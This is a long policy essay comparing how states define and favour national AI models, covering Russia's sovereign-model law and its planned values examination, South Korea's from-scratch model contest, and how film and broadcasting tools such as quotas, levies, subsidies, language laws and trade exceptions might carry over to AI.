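| Values | Confirmed compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Same |

Pepeliaev Group interprets Russian control to mean that the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second citizenship holds more than 50% of the votes. A Moscow company whose majority owner is also an Israeli citizen would not qualify, even if it had trained its model entirely on Russian literature. Thotahewage and Tarasenko put the threshold at 50% or more of the capital, so a company owned equally by a Russian and a foreign investor could qualify.

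The first draft, published in March 2026, was much stricter and required models with either status to be trained only on data of Russian origin and developed only by Russian citizens. Companies objected that no existing model could meet all the criteria for sovereignty, because every Russian developer used foreign components and open datasets. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that the government then dropped both demands. It also cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and removed a separate category of "trusted" models for government offices and critical infrastructure. The revised bill contained no power to ban foreign models outright. Such a ban would have shut down working Russian services built on DeepSeek and other open models.

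The retreat made sense given the state of the industry. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five leading Russian models and concluded that four were built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The exception was GigaChat, from the state-run bank Sber, whose developers admitted that DeepSeek's V3 had inspired it. The search company Yandex stated in its documentation that it began training with Qwen's parameters because this took about a tenth of the time. An industry source quoted in the Russian press in June thought that Sber's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. On that view, a model built from a Chinese one can count as a Russian national model if a Russian company controls it and runs it in Russia.

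Developers can operate without either status, but those with one can receive government money, guarantees and access to state data. They may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. Canada's creators are fighting to prevent this kind of exception.

The largest advantage may be a captive market, because the government can name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer.

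The general provisions of Russia's AI law took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rules on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), if the government reserves a sector for sovereign or national models, other models already in use there on 1 March 2027 may stay until 1 September 2032, provided that their data is stored and processed in Russia. A hospital could therefore keep using a Chinese open-weight model on a Russian server for more than five years after the rules begin. During that period, the location of the data would matter more than the model's origin or the views in its output.

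Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for Russia's technology industry, thinks the law's real effect will be to cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex. The criteria under discussion in August gave this view some support, because they would have required the developer of a national model to own exclusive rights to its architecture and code, apart from some open-source components. Market participants estimated that about 90% of Russian AI developers would not be able to meet them, according to Sostav's *Правительство определило требования к национальным ИИ-моделям* (2026), a report in a Russian trade publication. Later drafts put more weight on whether a developer controls the model's essential characteristics and can freely retrain it.

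### An examination in traditional values

The values clause has no equivalent in MAPL or the definition of European works. Putin gave the reason for it in November 2026, arguing that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly passes them on to its users. But now that the demand for Russian-only data is gone, a developer can meet every test of ownership and location with a model trained mostly on foreign text. The values test is the only one of the four that applies to the model's output.

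The law left the procedure to the government. In August officials and companies were discussing a scheme in which accredited laboratories would examine the models, partly by trying to trick them into breaking their restrictions. *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (Antipov, 2026) reported that nobody planned to draw up a new list of values, because Presidential Decree No. 809 of 2022 already had one. The main unsolved problem was how to turn ideas such as civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory into measurable criteria. The decree also lists human rights, mercy and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Almost any commercial chatbot will produce favorable answers about mercy, so the test result depends heavily on which questions the examiners choose and which answers they mark as correct.

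The Ministry of Digital Development published draft rules for public comment on 27 November, and they were still drafts in early December. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would carry out the examination at the state's expense. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), a report by an independent Russian broadcaster, gives the details. A developer would:

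- disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- confirm that its servers are in Russia;
- give the laboratory unlimited access to the model through its programming interface.

The laboratory would then ask the model test questions and compare its answers with reference data, partly using other AI models as judges.

Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) reports that a developer whose model passed the examination would still have to apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission would make the final decision, and successful models would go on a public register. The August plan had involved several laboratories and left the decision to the ministry, whereas the new version concentrates testing in one institute and moves the decision up to the commission.

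The draft has obvious weaknesses as a test of values. The test questions would be updated and published no more than once a year, so a developer could train a model to answer the published set correctly without changing the rest of its behaviour. A laboratory that tests through the programming interface would see answers only after any filter had acted on them, so it could pass a model whose unfiltered answers had not changed. Didenko and colleagues found that a model's apparent values shifted a great deal with the choice of scenarios, and the Russian examiners would face the same problem. The AI judges' own leanings would also affect the results.

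Companies whose models are tested may also help write the test. Yandex presented the government with a plan for a national set of test questions and model answers, according to *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр* (2026), a report in the Russian weekly Аргументы Недели. A company that helps design the test will probably find it easier to pass than its competitors will. It may also steer the examiners towards questions that a filter can handle, which would suit developers who want the status without expensive retraining.

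The scheme could still be workable. Film regulators avoided judging a work's spirit partly because such judgements were slow and hard to repeat. A laboratory can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight and repeat the test after each update. The results may measure Russian values poorly, but they will be numerical, so a ministry can set a pass mark. Regulators may therefore have a weaker preference for formal tests in AI than they had in broadcasting.

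### What "built from scratch" means in South Korea

South Korea has argued about a model's origin more openly than Russia. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, to compete for state support with their own models. The government supplies computing power and data and eliminates teams in stages. It wanted models built "from scratch", but in January 2026 it became clear that the competitors understood this phrase differently.

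The first accusation came from the head of a rival firm, who claimed that Upstage, a start-up, had derived its model from one by China's Zhipu AI because some of the parameters looked alike. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. Critics then noticed that SK Telecom's design resembled DeepSeek's. Naver's problem was more serious, because its model's vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can use, was nearly identical to Qwen's. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder but said that the core of the model was its own.

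The ministry answered that developers could use open-source designs but had to train the parameters themselves from scratch. In mid-January it eliminated Naver for failing the independence requirement, although Naver's overall score was among the top four. It eliminated NC AI because of its score. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG stayed in, and the ministry later added Motif Technologies.

Naver lost its place for using one component from Qwen, while Yandex may obtain national status in Russia for a model that started entirely from Qwen's parameters. Both governments let developers borrow a model's design, but South Korea forbids borrowing trained parameters, and Russia forbids it only for sovereign models.

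Naver's case also resembles Bryan Adams's, because a foreign contribution to one part decided the status of the whole. The CRTC could solve that problem by counting shares of a songwriting credit, which performing rights societies already record. Nobody records shares of a model, and it is unclear what a half share would mean. For example, a vision encoder may hold only a small part of a model's parameters, but the model cannot process images without it.

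The contest tests whether Korean engineers can build a large model without depending on a foreign one, which is a reasonable aim for industrial policy. The dispute had almost nothing to do with Korean values, because an image encoder is unlikely to affect what a chatbot says about the duty to care for one's parents. The South Korean complaint about Dokdo would need a different test.

### What future tests will measure

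The record suggests that lawmakers will keep choosing facts that a company can document, and that domestic companies will press for tests they can pass. By the end of 2028, among countries whose laws or funding rules define a national, sovereign or domestic AI model, more will probably test the developer's ownership or the location of development or data than test the model's answers against named national values. This comparison excludes tests of training data, technical independence and how well a model handles the national language.

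Russia's law tests ownership, data-centre location and values, so it is evidence for both sides. But parliament wrote the ownership and data-centre rules into the statute and left officials to work out the values test, which supports the reasoning. South Korea's contest is for domestic teams and has no values test, so it is evidence for the side of ownership and location. Two countries are very little evidence, and the prediction would be much less safe if it covered every rule on how models behave. China's 2023 rules, for instance, regulate the answers of AI services regardless of who built them and do not define a national model.

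Once applications open in March 2027, Russia should provide a better test of how much the values clause matters, because most applicants will already have Russian owners and servers. If the institute refuses a model from Sber or Yandex because of the answers it gives, values will have become a real condition of national status. If every refusal concerns shareholders, servers or licences, the clause will have worked much like the older tests.

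## Which protective tools carry over to AI

Classifying something as national has an effect only once a state attaches an advantage to that status. Most of the older tools do so by counting things officials can see, such as songs, film titles or ticket sales. Each tool has a rough equivalent in AI, but officials often have less to count.

| Tool | What officials count or check | Nearest equivalent in AI |
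|---|---|---|
| Airtime quota | Songs or hours broadcast | Minimum share of local text in training data |
| Catalogue share and prominence | Titles on offer, places on the opening screen | Preference for local sources in answers |
| Levy | Revenue from tickets or subscriptions | Payments by AI firms |
| Subsidy | Production costs | Public money for models and datasets |
| Language law | Signs, contracts, manuals | Duty to serve users in the national language |
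| Public purchasing | Little used for films or broadcasts | Conditions in government contracts |

### Quotas for airtime and for training data

France's 40% quota for French-language songs applies during the hours when many people listen, so a station can't meet it by playing them overnight. At least half of those songs must come from new artists or be new releases. Some stations filled much of the quota by repeating a few hits, so in 2016 parliament changed how plays are counted. If a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the plays above that half no longer count toward the quota.

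A quota for training data would cause much worse repetition in a small language. Suppose the language has 5 billion tokens of usable text, and a law requires 5% of a model's pretraining text to be in that language. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was, 5% is 750 billion. The developer would have to train on every usable book, newspaper and web page 150 times.

A model learns less from each repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in 2023 and fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

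*Worth in fresh text = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]*

U is the amount of distinct text, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. With 5 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives these results.

| Passes through the text | Tokens counted towards the quota | Share of 15 trillion | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 0.03% | 5 billion |
| 4 | 20 billion | 0.13% | 19 billion |
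| 16 | 80 billion | 0.53% | 53 billion |
| 150 | 750 billion | 5% | 82 billion |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as having four times as much text, but training on it 150 times is only about as good as having 16 times as much. The formula behind these estimates comes from models trained only on the repeated text, so it is only a rough guide to a small language inside a multilingual model.

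The developer could avoid the repetition by training on less text overall. For 20 billion local tokens to make up 5% of the total, the total would have to be 400 billion, less than 3% of what Apertus used, and the model would probably be worse at almost everything. Machine translation could also meet the quota, but it would fill it with foreign books and news in the local language. Or the law could apply the percentage only to a final stage of training, where mixing the 20 billion local tokens with 20 billion others would reach 50%. This might be the most useful version of the rule, since late additions gave most of the benefit in the small experiment on pretraining text by Tice and colleagues. But the percentage itself means little, because the same local text could make up 0.13% of one training run and half of another.

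Even if developers could meet a quota for local training data, it would not determine the model's answers. A 40% quota for French songs directly controls what a radio station broadcasts, whereas a model's answers depend on what users ask. Suppose that 30% of the training passages about great poets praise the national poet and 70% praise Shakespeare. A model that always gave its most likely answer might name Shakespeare every time. Raising the local share to 45% might change nothing, while raising it to 55% might change every answer. Models usually generate text with some randomness, which makes the change less abrupt, and fine-tuning can shift the answers again.

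Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Laval University, described the same tendency to Canadian MPs in October 2025. She said that models reproduce statistically average patterns and so reinforce the most common styles (House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, *Evidence*, 2025). She wanted more diverse training data, which would probably give a model more information about small cultures but would not guarantee them any particular share of its answers.

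### Catalogues, opening screens and answers

Without the European Union's prominence rule, a streaming service with 1,000 titles could meet the 30% catalogue quota by buying 300 cheap European films and hiding them.

Quebec's legislature unanimously passed a similar law for French in December 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French language content* (2025) reports the figure the law responds to: only 8.5% of the 10,000 most-streamed songs in Quebec in 2023 were in French. The law's text, Québec Official Publisher's *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (2025), defines discoverability as the online availability of content and the ease of finding it, "in particular by a person not searching for it". The law leaves the required percentages of French content to later regulations. It also lets the minister and a platform agree on substitute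 measures for up to four years, if those measures serve the law's aims at least as well.

When the law passed, the government had not set a date for it to take effect, and legal scrutiny was likely, according to the law firm Cassels' summary, *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio* (2025). During the 2026 election campaign, Plante (2026) reported in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* that the Parti Québécois wanted to require 30% French-language content on large platforms.

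A chatbot is most like a streaming service when a user asks it for three films to watch tonight. A regulator could require one of the three to be in French and check compliance by asking the question a few thousand times. Quebec's government might be able to do this under its existing law, which lets it regulate recommendations and extend the rules to other services that give access to cultural content. It is less clear whether a chatbot that only names a film "offers" it in the legal sense.

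For most other questions the comparison is poor. A chatbot that searches the web may list its sources, and an official could count the local ones. But a user who asks about tenancy law needs local sources anyway, and one who asks about a rare disease needs the best medical evidence, wherever it comes from. When a chatbot answers without searching, there is no list to count. A chatbot also often gives only one answer, and any local content the user did not want makes that answer worse, whereas an opening screen can show a French series beside thirty others with little inconvenience to the viewer.

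### Levies and licences

French cinemas pay a 10.72% tax on the price of each ticket, whatever the film's nationality. The money goes to the national film centre, which uses it to support French cinema, so ticket sales for American hits help fund French films.

A state could tax chatbot subscriptions in the same way. If a million people in a country paid $20 a month, annual revenue would be $240 million, and a 5% levy would raise $12 million. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that would buy 6 million hours, about as much computing as Apertus needed. So even a fairly small country could raise a useful sum, though not enough to match the leading companies.

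Deciding what to tax would be harder for AI than for cinema. Nearly all of a cinema's ticket revenue comes from films, but much of an AI company's revenue comes from programming and office work, which don't compete with any country's culture. Many chatbot users pay nothing. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays the developer nothing, so a tax on the developer's local revenue would miss it. Canada's levy on streaming services has already caused a trade dispute, and a levy on AI would probably affect several of the same American companies.

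Creators' organisations mostly ask for licence fees instead of a levy. A licence fee goes to the owner of a work for permission to use it, which the owner can refuse. A levy is compulsory, and the state can spend the money on new work by people whose earlier work no developer used. Copibec (2026), a Quebec society that collects payments for authors and publishers, offers to issue licences together with its counterpart Access Copyright.

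A market for licences exists, at least in music. The three largest record companies licensed their catalogues to the AI start-up Klay in November 2025, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's report *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026). But creators may not earn much from such licences. Jonathan Roberge, who holds a Quebec research chair on AI, told the committee that music streaming licences had not given artists a living. Another witness, Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié, said that AI relies less and less on human content. If so, developers would also pay less for it.

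### Public money for models and datasets

A government can avoid a fight over levies by supporting an industry from its own budget. When British MPs proposed a 5% levy on streaming services, the government said it had no plans for any levy, according to Reed Smith's *UK government responds to report on British film and high-end TV*. The government pointed instead to a £75 million package for the screen industry between 2026 and 2029.

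Subsidies carry over to AI fairly easily because a ministry can pay for computing or salaries much as it pays for a film crew. Canada's June 2026 AI strategy includes $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding, according to The Canadian Press' *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (2026). Most of the strategy's measures have little to do with culture.

The main difference between funding films and funding AI models is how long the result lasts. People still watch French films from the 1960s, but a subsidised model may be out of date within a year or so. Roberge warned the committee that Canada could spend billions and never keep pace with Silicon Valley. A good dataset lasts longer because developers can reuse it for each new model. One promising project is the Heritage Lab, a closed model based on Inuktitut material from the education system. It is meant to help with translation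 and give Inuit communities access to their heritage through a system they develop themselves.

A government that publishes its dataset openly will help foreign developers too. This is useful if it wants chatbots to know the language, and is probably the cheapest way to reach people who will never use the national model. But a government that wants to build a domestic industry will have given away something its own companies might have sold. Indigenous groups have another reason to keep data closed, since many want to control who uses their stories and for what.

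### Language laws

France's Toubon Law requires companies to use French in advertisements, product instructions and many workplace documents, though they can add translations. In 2006 a French court ordered a subsidiary of General Electric to pay about half a million euros because it had given employees software and manuals only in English.

The government's original bill would also have required private companies and broadcasters to use officially approved French words where these existed, for instance instead of English technical terms. The Constitutional Council struck down this requirement in July 1994. It held that the state could require private speakers to use French in certain settings but could not tell them which French words to use, because the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 protects free expression. The state could still impose the official terms on its own offices.

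Quebec's 1977 Charter of the French Language originally required commercial signs to be in French only. The Supreme Court of Canada found this incompatible with free expression in 1988, and since 1993 the general rule has allowed other languages if French is markedly predominant. The charter also requires software to be available in French if a French version exists.

Russia's recent language law is narrower than the speeches about it suggest. Since 1 March 2026 shops have had to put notices such as "open" and "sale" in Russian, and any translation must match the Russian in font, size and colour. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Watered-Down Version of Russian Language Protection Law*, smaller businesses face fines of 500 to 10,000 rubles, or about $6.50 to $128. The law exempts advertisements and registered brand names, which were covered in the first version of the bill until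 businesses and officials called that version excessive. The law also bans the Latin alphabet in the names of new housing developments, but experts expected this to affect less than 7% of those under construction.

The equivalent duty for AI would be to serve users in the national language. This would change little for French or Russian, because the big chatbots already answer in both. Speakers of smaller languages would gain more, but only if the law set a standard of quality. A company could easily comply with a rule that its chatbot must "work in Mongolian" even if the chatbot worked badly. A regulator could instead require the chatbot's error rate on a set of Mongolian tasks to be no more than, say, twice its error rate in English. Companies could then improve the model or withdraw it, and some might withdraw it from a small market.

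A language requirement would also do little for a government that cares about values. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models survey questions in a country's own language, only one model's answers moved closer to those of the country's people, and only slightly. The French ruling suggests a legal limit. A law that made a private chatbot use the state's preferred name for a disputed sea would resemble the rule on official vocabulary that the Constitutional Council rejected. But no French court has decided whether a chatbot's answers have the same protection as a person's speech, and many countries have weaker courts or weaker guarantees of free speech.

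### What a government can demand as a customer

Film and music policy has little precedent for public purchasing because the main customers are private viewers and listeners. The closest is the public broadcaster, which commissions programmes with public money. AI is different because tax offices, schools and hospitals can all use it, and together they can be among a country's largest customers.

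Purchasing avoids many of the problems of the other tools. A ministry that wants a chatbot for schools can include test questions in the tender, run them on each product and reject the products that fail. It doesn't have to define national text or trace where a model came from, and often it doesn't need a new law. If the answers get worse after an update, it can withhold payment.

The United States has already used procurement to promote particular values in AI. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, which it called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order did not cover the versions that companies sell to the public, which made it easier to adopt but limited its reach. A company can sell the government a version with special instructions and leave its public versions unchanged.

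Purchasing conditions can also hurt the companies a government wants to help. Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, told The Canadian Press that the government should buy AI only from suppliers that promise not to use content without permission. He named Cohere as a company that Ottawa is supporting and that should follow copyright law. Publishers including the Toronto Star have sued Cohere in the United States, alleging that it copied their articles without permission.

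### Canada's argument over content rules

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the heritage committee on 29 October 2025 that the usual rules on minimum content and promotion "simply do not map onto AI". In his opening statement, *We Need More Canada in the Training Data* (Geist, 2025), he also warned that such rules could backfire, because developers can leave out works that are costly or risky to include. He proposed disclosure of datasets, fewer barriers to access and public AI systems that use Canadian content. He also wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining like the European one, which lets owners opt out.

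His main precedent was the Online News Act of 2023, which required large platforms to pay for news. Meta responded by blocking news on its services in Canada. Nikita Roy, who trains journalists to use AI, gave the committee a more direct example. She said that because Canadian publishers had sued OpenAI, ChatGPT showed none of their news to users and offered news from outside Canada instead.

Geist's claim that the rules do not map onto AI is mostly right about training quotas, given the arithmetic for small languages. It is less convincing for chatbots that recommend films or cite web pages, because a regulator can count the recommendations or citations. The precedent for Geist's claim about backfiring is Meta's decision to block news, which it made because the law required it to pay. A quota instead obliges a company to include more local content, and the company could escape it only by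 leaving the country or ignoring the rule. The Meta precedent is therefore a stronger argument against payment and consent requirements than against the content rules Geist was criticising.

The committee published its report in April 2026, after seven meetings with 43 witnesses. None of its thirteen recommendations sets a quota, a prominence rule or a levy for AI. Instead the committee asked the government to:

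- require developers to get consent before they train on copyrighted works;
- make developers disclose their training data;
- pay for Canadian data infrastructure and for AI tools trained on material that represents Canada;
- require labels on AI-generated content.

The committee avoided the tools that Geist had said would not fit, but its first recommendation included the consent rule he feared most. In his reply, *AI Without Canada*, Geist argued that the rule would make Canada an outlier. The European Union allows text and data mining unless the copyright owner objects. Japan allows it with no opt-out, except where it would unreasonably harm owners, and Singapore has an exception that covers commercial use. Geist also said that most of the witnesses came from rights-holders' organisations and cultural associations.

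Speaking to MPs for the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, Desrochers (2026) said in *Comparution dans le cadre de l’étude sur les opportunités* that Canadian copyright law already requires consent before any industrial use of a work. The coalition wants a clear promise not to add an exception, rather than a new mechanism. It believes developers will negotiate once they stop hoping for an exception. Australia has made such a promise, and the British government no longer favours a broad exception with an opt-out, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

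Much of this dispute depends on what the current law means. Geist thinks most AI training would count as fair dealing, the Canadian rule that allows some uses, such as research, without permission. Leaving the law alone will give creators most of the consent rights they want if the courts side with them, but not if the courts agree with Geist. Canadian news companies sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024, but had no verdict by June 2026.

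Both sides may exaggerate how much a consent rule would affect models. A music industry witness quoted in University Affairs' *Leaders from the creative industries urge Parliament to act* said AI companies had already scraped nearly every song by a Canadian songwriter. If so, the rule might not remove Canadian works from existing models, but it could leave future models with fewer new Canadian works.

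The Canadian government has still not chosen. Its June strategy did not mention copyright. On 19 November it named twelve members of a new council on AI and culture, including people from the Directors Guild, music publishing, Ubisoft and an AI institute. According to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026), culture minister Marc Miller wants AI to reflect the "values, priorities and realities of Canada's cultural sector". The sector's values may differ from those of Canadians in general.

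### Which tools states will use first

Subsidies and government purchasing are easier to run for AI than quotas, and they win support from recipients at home before they anger companies abroad. History alone would suggest that states start with quotas, since Britain set its film quota in 1927 but did not start lending money to film producers until 1949. Quotas appeal to finance ministries because exhibitors and broadcasters bear the cost, but an AI quota is so hard to define and check that this advantage counts for much less.

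In most countries that have adopted AI-specific measures to favour their own language, culture or values by the end of 2028, the first one backed by money or legal force will probably have been a subsidy or a purchasing rule. Duties to serve users in the national language should come next, followed by compulsory payments, prominence rules for answers and, last, training-data quotas. This prediction fails if another tool came first in at least half of these countries, or if more of them have a training-data quota than a language duty. General language laws that also cover chatbots do not count.

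Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the pattern of governments using subsidies and purchasing rules before regulating chatbots directly. South Korea began by giving its chosen teams computing power and data, and Canada began with funding and promises about the government's own use of AI. The American order on neutrality was a purchasing rule. Russia's AI law combines subsidies with purchasing rules, and its demand for Russian-only training data, in effect a 100% quota, was dropped after the first draft. China is the clearest exception because it regulated chatbots' answers directly in 2023. Quebec could become another if it applies its discoverability law to chatbots before it pays for a French-language model or sets conditions for buying one.

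## Trade exceptions and pressure from exporting countries

Governments rarely object when another state subsidizes a national model, but they often object to a quota, a levy or a ban on foreign suppliers, because it takes sales away from their exporters. They can respond by bringing a case under a trade agreement or threatening tariffs. Many states avoided part of this problem for film and broadcasting by keeping culture out of their trade commitments. That protection has many gaps, and it is unclear whether it covers AI models.

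### How culture stayed partly outside trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 obliges members to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones once they clear customs. Film quotas favor domestic films, but several European governments already had them, so the negotiators added Article IV, which lets a country reserve a minimum share of cinema screen time for national films. The country must calculate the share over at least a year and generally may not divide the remaining time among foreign suppliers. The article also leaves the quotas open to later negotiation.

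In the early 1960s the United States asked whether Article IV covered television programmes, and GATT members never agreed on an answer. GATT covers only goods, and a television broadcast, unlike a reel of film, looks more like a service.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Under GATS, a government owes foreign companies open access and equal treatment only in the sectors it lists. The United States wanted Europe to list audiovisual services, and France wanted to exempt culture outright. In December 1993, just before the deadline for the trade round, the negotiators gave up on settling the matter. The European Community and most other governments left the sector off their lists, and fewer than 20 governments made any commitment in it. The phrase "cultural exception" therefore appears nowhere in GATS, and the exception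 exists only because governments did not list the sector.

New Zealand did list the sector. A government that took office in 1999 wanted quotas for local programmes but found that they would break the country's commitments, so it relied instead on public funding and voluntary targets for broadcasters.

### The UNESCO convention

In October 2005 UNESCO's members adopted the convention on cultural diversity by 148 votes to 2, with four abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it. Its main provision affirms states' sovereign right to protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions on their territory. France and Canada, which led the campaign for the convention, wanted a treaty equal in status to the WTO's rules.

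The 2005 UNESCO convention on the diversity of cultural expressions is much weaker than WTO trade rules. Under Article 20, parties must not subordinate the convention to other treaties, but their rights and obligations under those treaties stay the same. A country that has promised at the WTO to open its film market therefore can't use the convention to escape that promise. Parties that disagree about the convention can negotiate or go through conciliation, but the result of conciliation isn't binding. The United States, the largest exporter of films, never joined the convention.

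The convention has been more useful to governments when they negotiate a trade deal than after they sign it. It gives them an agreed reason to refuse commitments on culture, and the European Union routinely excludes audiovisual services from its trade agreements.

### The North American exemption and its price

Canada has had a broader exemption in its agreements with the United States since 1989. It covers publishing, film, music, radio and television, according to Pierre's brief for the Cultural Policy Hub in Toronto, *A Primer on CUSMA and the Cultural and Creative Industries*. CUSMA is the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement of 2020, which Americans call the USMCA. The exemption lets Canada keep broadcasting quotas and production funds that would otherwise break the agreement.

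The same article of the agreement makes the exemption expensive to use, because it lets the United States respond with a measure of "equivalent commercial effect" to any Canadian measure that would otherwise break the agreement. Suppose a levy that relies on the exemption costs American streaming services $200 million a year. Washington could then impose tariffs that cost Canadian lumber exporters about the same amount. Sawmill owners in British Columbia, who have no stake in television drama, would have good reason to lobby against the levy.

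The threat of retaliation can be enough to get a foreign company back into a protected market. In 1994 the CRTC removed the American channel Country Music Television from the list of channels that cable companies could carry, because the CRTC had licensed a Canadian country music channel. The United States threatened retaliation, and the two channels settled when the American one took a stake in its Canadian rival.

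### Magazines and films at the WTO

The North American exemption doesn't apply at the WTO, as Canada found out in a dispute over split-run magazines. A split-run is an edition of a foreign magazine that keeps most of the articles but carries advertisements aimed at local readers. Sales at home have already paid for the articles, so the publisher can sell the local advertising cheaply. Canada had banned imports of split-runs since 1965. In 1993 *Sports Illustrated* avoided the ban by sending its pages electronically to a printer in Ontario, and in 1995 parliament responded with an 80% tax on the value of the advertisements in split-runs.

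When the United States complained, Canada argued that it was taxing advertising, a service on which it had made no GATS commitment. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in 1997, reasoning that a magazine is a physical product that combines articles and advertisements, so the rules on goods apply even if the rules on services do too. Canada taxed only split-runs, which competed directly with Canadian magazines, so the tax protected its own publishers. The Appellate Body also objected to Canada's support for postage, because GATT allows subsidies paid directly to domestic producers and this money went to the post office instead.

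Canada then tried to stop foreign publishers from selling advertising aimed at Canadians, and the United States threatened tariffs on goods such as steel. A 1999 settlement eventually let foreign magazines use up to 18% of their advertising space for these advertisements. The Canadian government set up a fund for Canadian magazines.

The second dispute concerned China's rule that only state-owned companies could import books, films, DVDs and music recordings. When it joined the WTO in 2001, China had promised to let other companies import them. It defended the rule under GATT's exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, arguing that its chosen importers also screened the content. In December 2009 the Appellate Body ruled against China, holding that the import monopoly was not "necessary" because government officials could screen the works themselves and let other companies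 import them. The United States had not challenged China's right to censor, and the ruling did not limit that right.

The Chinese ruling suggests that under trade law a state can more easily defend a check on content than a rule reserving business for its own companies. A government might therefore be able to defend requiring every chatbot, foreign or domestic, to pass the same values test. It would probably lose if it allowed only domestic chatbots and called this a moral safeguard.

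WTO rulings have had less force since December 2019, when the Appellate Body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now often avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal. Direct threats between governments have therefore become more important.

### South Korea halves its quota

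South Korea required cinemas to show Korean films on 146 days a year. The United States wanted this quota cut before it would open free-trade talks. In January 2006 the South Korean government announced that it would halve the quota to 73 days, and the two countries launched the talks about a week later. Film stars protested, but the cut took effect on 1 July.

The government offered the industry about 400 billion won (roughly $400 million at the time) over five years, half of it to come from a new charge on cinema tickets. The trade agreement, which took effect in 2012, then made 73 days the maximum quota. A later Korean government can spend more on film, but it can't restore the old quota without breaking the agreement. Korean films lost some of their audience share for a few years and then regained it, so the cut may have done less harm than the protesters feared.

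### Canada's streaming levy

In 2024 the CRTC told large foreign streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue into funds for Canadian content. According to *They Already Had Almost Everything*, by the trade lawyer Appleton (2026), the services challenged this in court and never paid, because the courts suspended the obligation. On 21 May 2026 the CRTC (2026) raised the requirement for video services to 15%, including the earlier 5%. The requirement applied to companies with at least 25 million Canadian dollars in annual Canadian broadcasting revenue. The CRTC still had to impose it on each company through later proceedings. Private Canadian broadcasters were to spend 25%, down from 30–45%, so the foreign companies would still have had the lower rate.

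Thirteen days later ministers told the CRTC to reverse course and promised $600 million a year in public money instead. The US ambassador and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the streamers, had both called for a change (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions*). Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the cost to consumers, saying nobody should have to pay an extra "$50" for streaming. Wilhelm (2026), in *What now?*, wrote that the government gave no evidence for that figure and pointed out that Canadians would now pay through their taxes whether or not they subscribed. In July the justice department told a court that the government intended to abolish the original 5% as well.

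Canada gained very little from these concessions. On 1 July the United States declined to extend CUSMA for another 16 years, so the agreement now faces annual reviews and will expire in 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it. The Canadian Press's *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026) reports that two weeks later the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, made clear that Canada would get no credit for the concessions.

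In August the two governments came close to a broader deal, but the talks collapsed on the evening of the 21st. American tariffs of 50% on billions of dollars of Canadian goods took effect just after midnight. Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, said that until the last session the Americans were asking Canada to drop its rule that streaming services make Canadian programmes prominent. Greer maintained that the American concern was the payments. The talks were mostly about goods such as steel, cars and lumber, and Appleton agrees with Canada's ambassador that no single issue ended the negotiations.

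Canada had been willing to discuss the payments but not the rules that protect French. In *Culture Off the Table*, Geist (2026) considers this a change of policy, because the cultural sector had long treated payments as fundamental. The government's choice is easy to understand, because public money can replace a levy but can't put a French-language series on Netflix's opening screen.

Ottawa kept its plan to end the payments even after the talks had failed. Park and Legree (2026), in *Finance committee calls on government to ‘strengthen’ Online Streaming Act*, reported that in September a parliamentary committee with a Liberal majority urged the Liberal government to keep the payments. The November budget provided the $600 million for the current fiscal year only. MediaPolicy.ca's *How Carney’s $600M culture budget compares to the CRTC Netflix tax* (2026) puts the cancelled cash levies at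 about $200 million, so taxpayers are contributing about three times as much. The $200 million slightly understates what the streamers would have owed, since the 15% rule would also have required them to spend on their own programmes.

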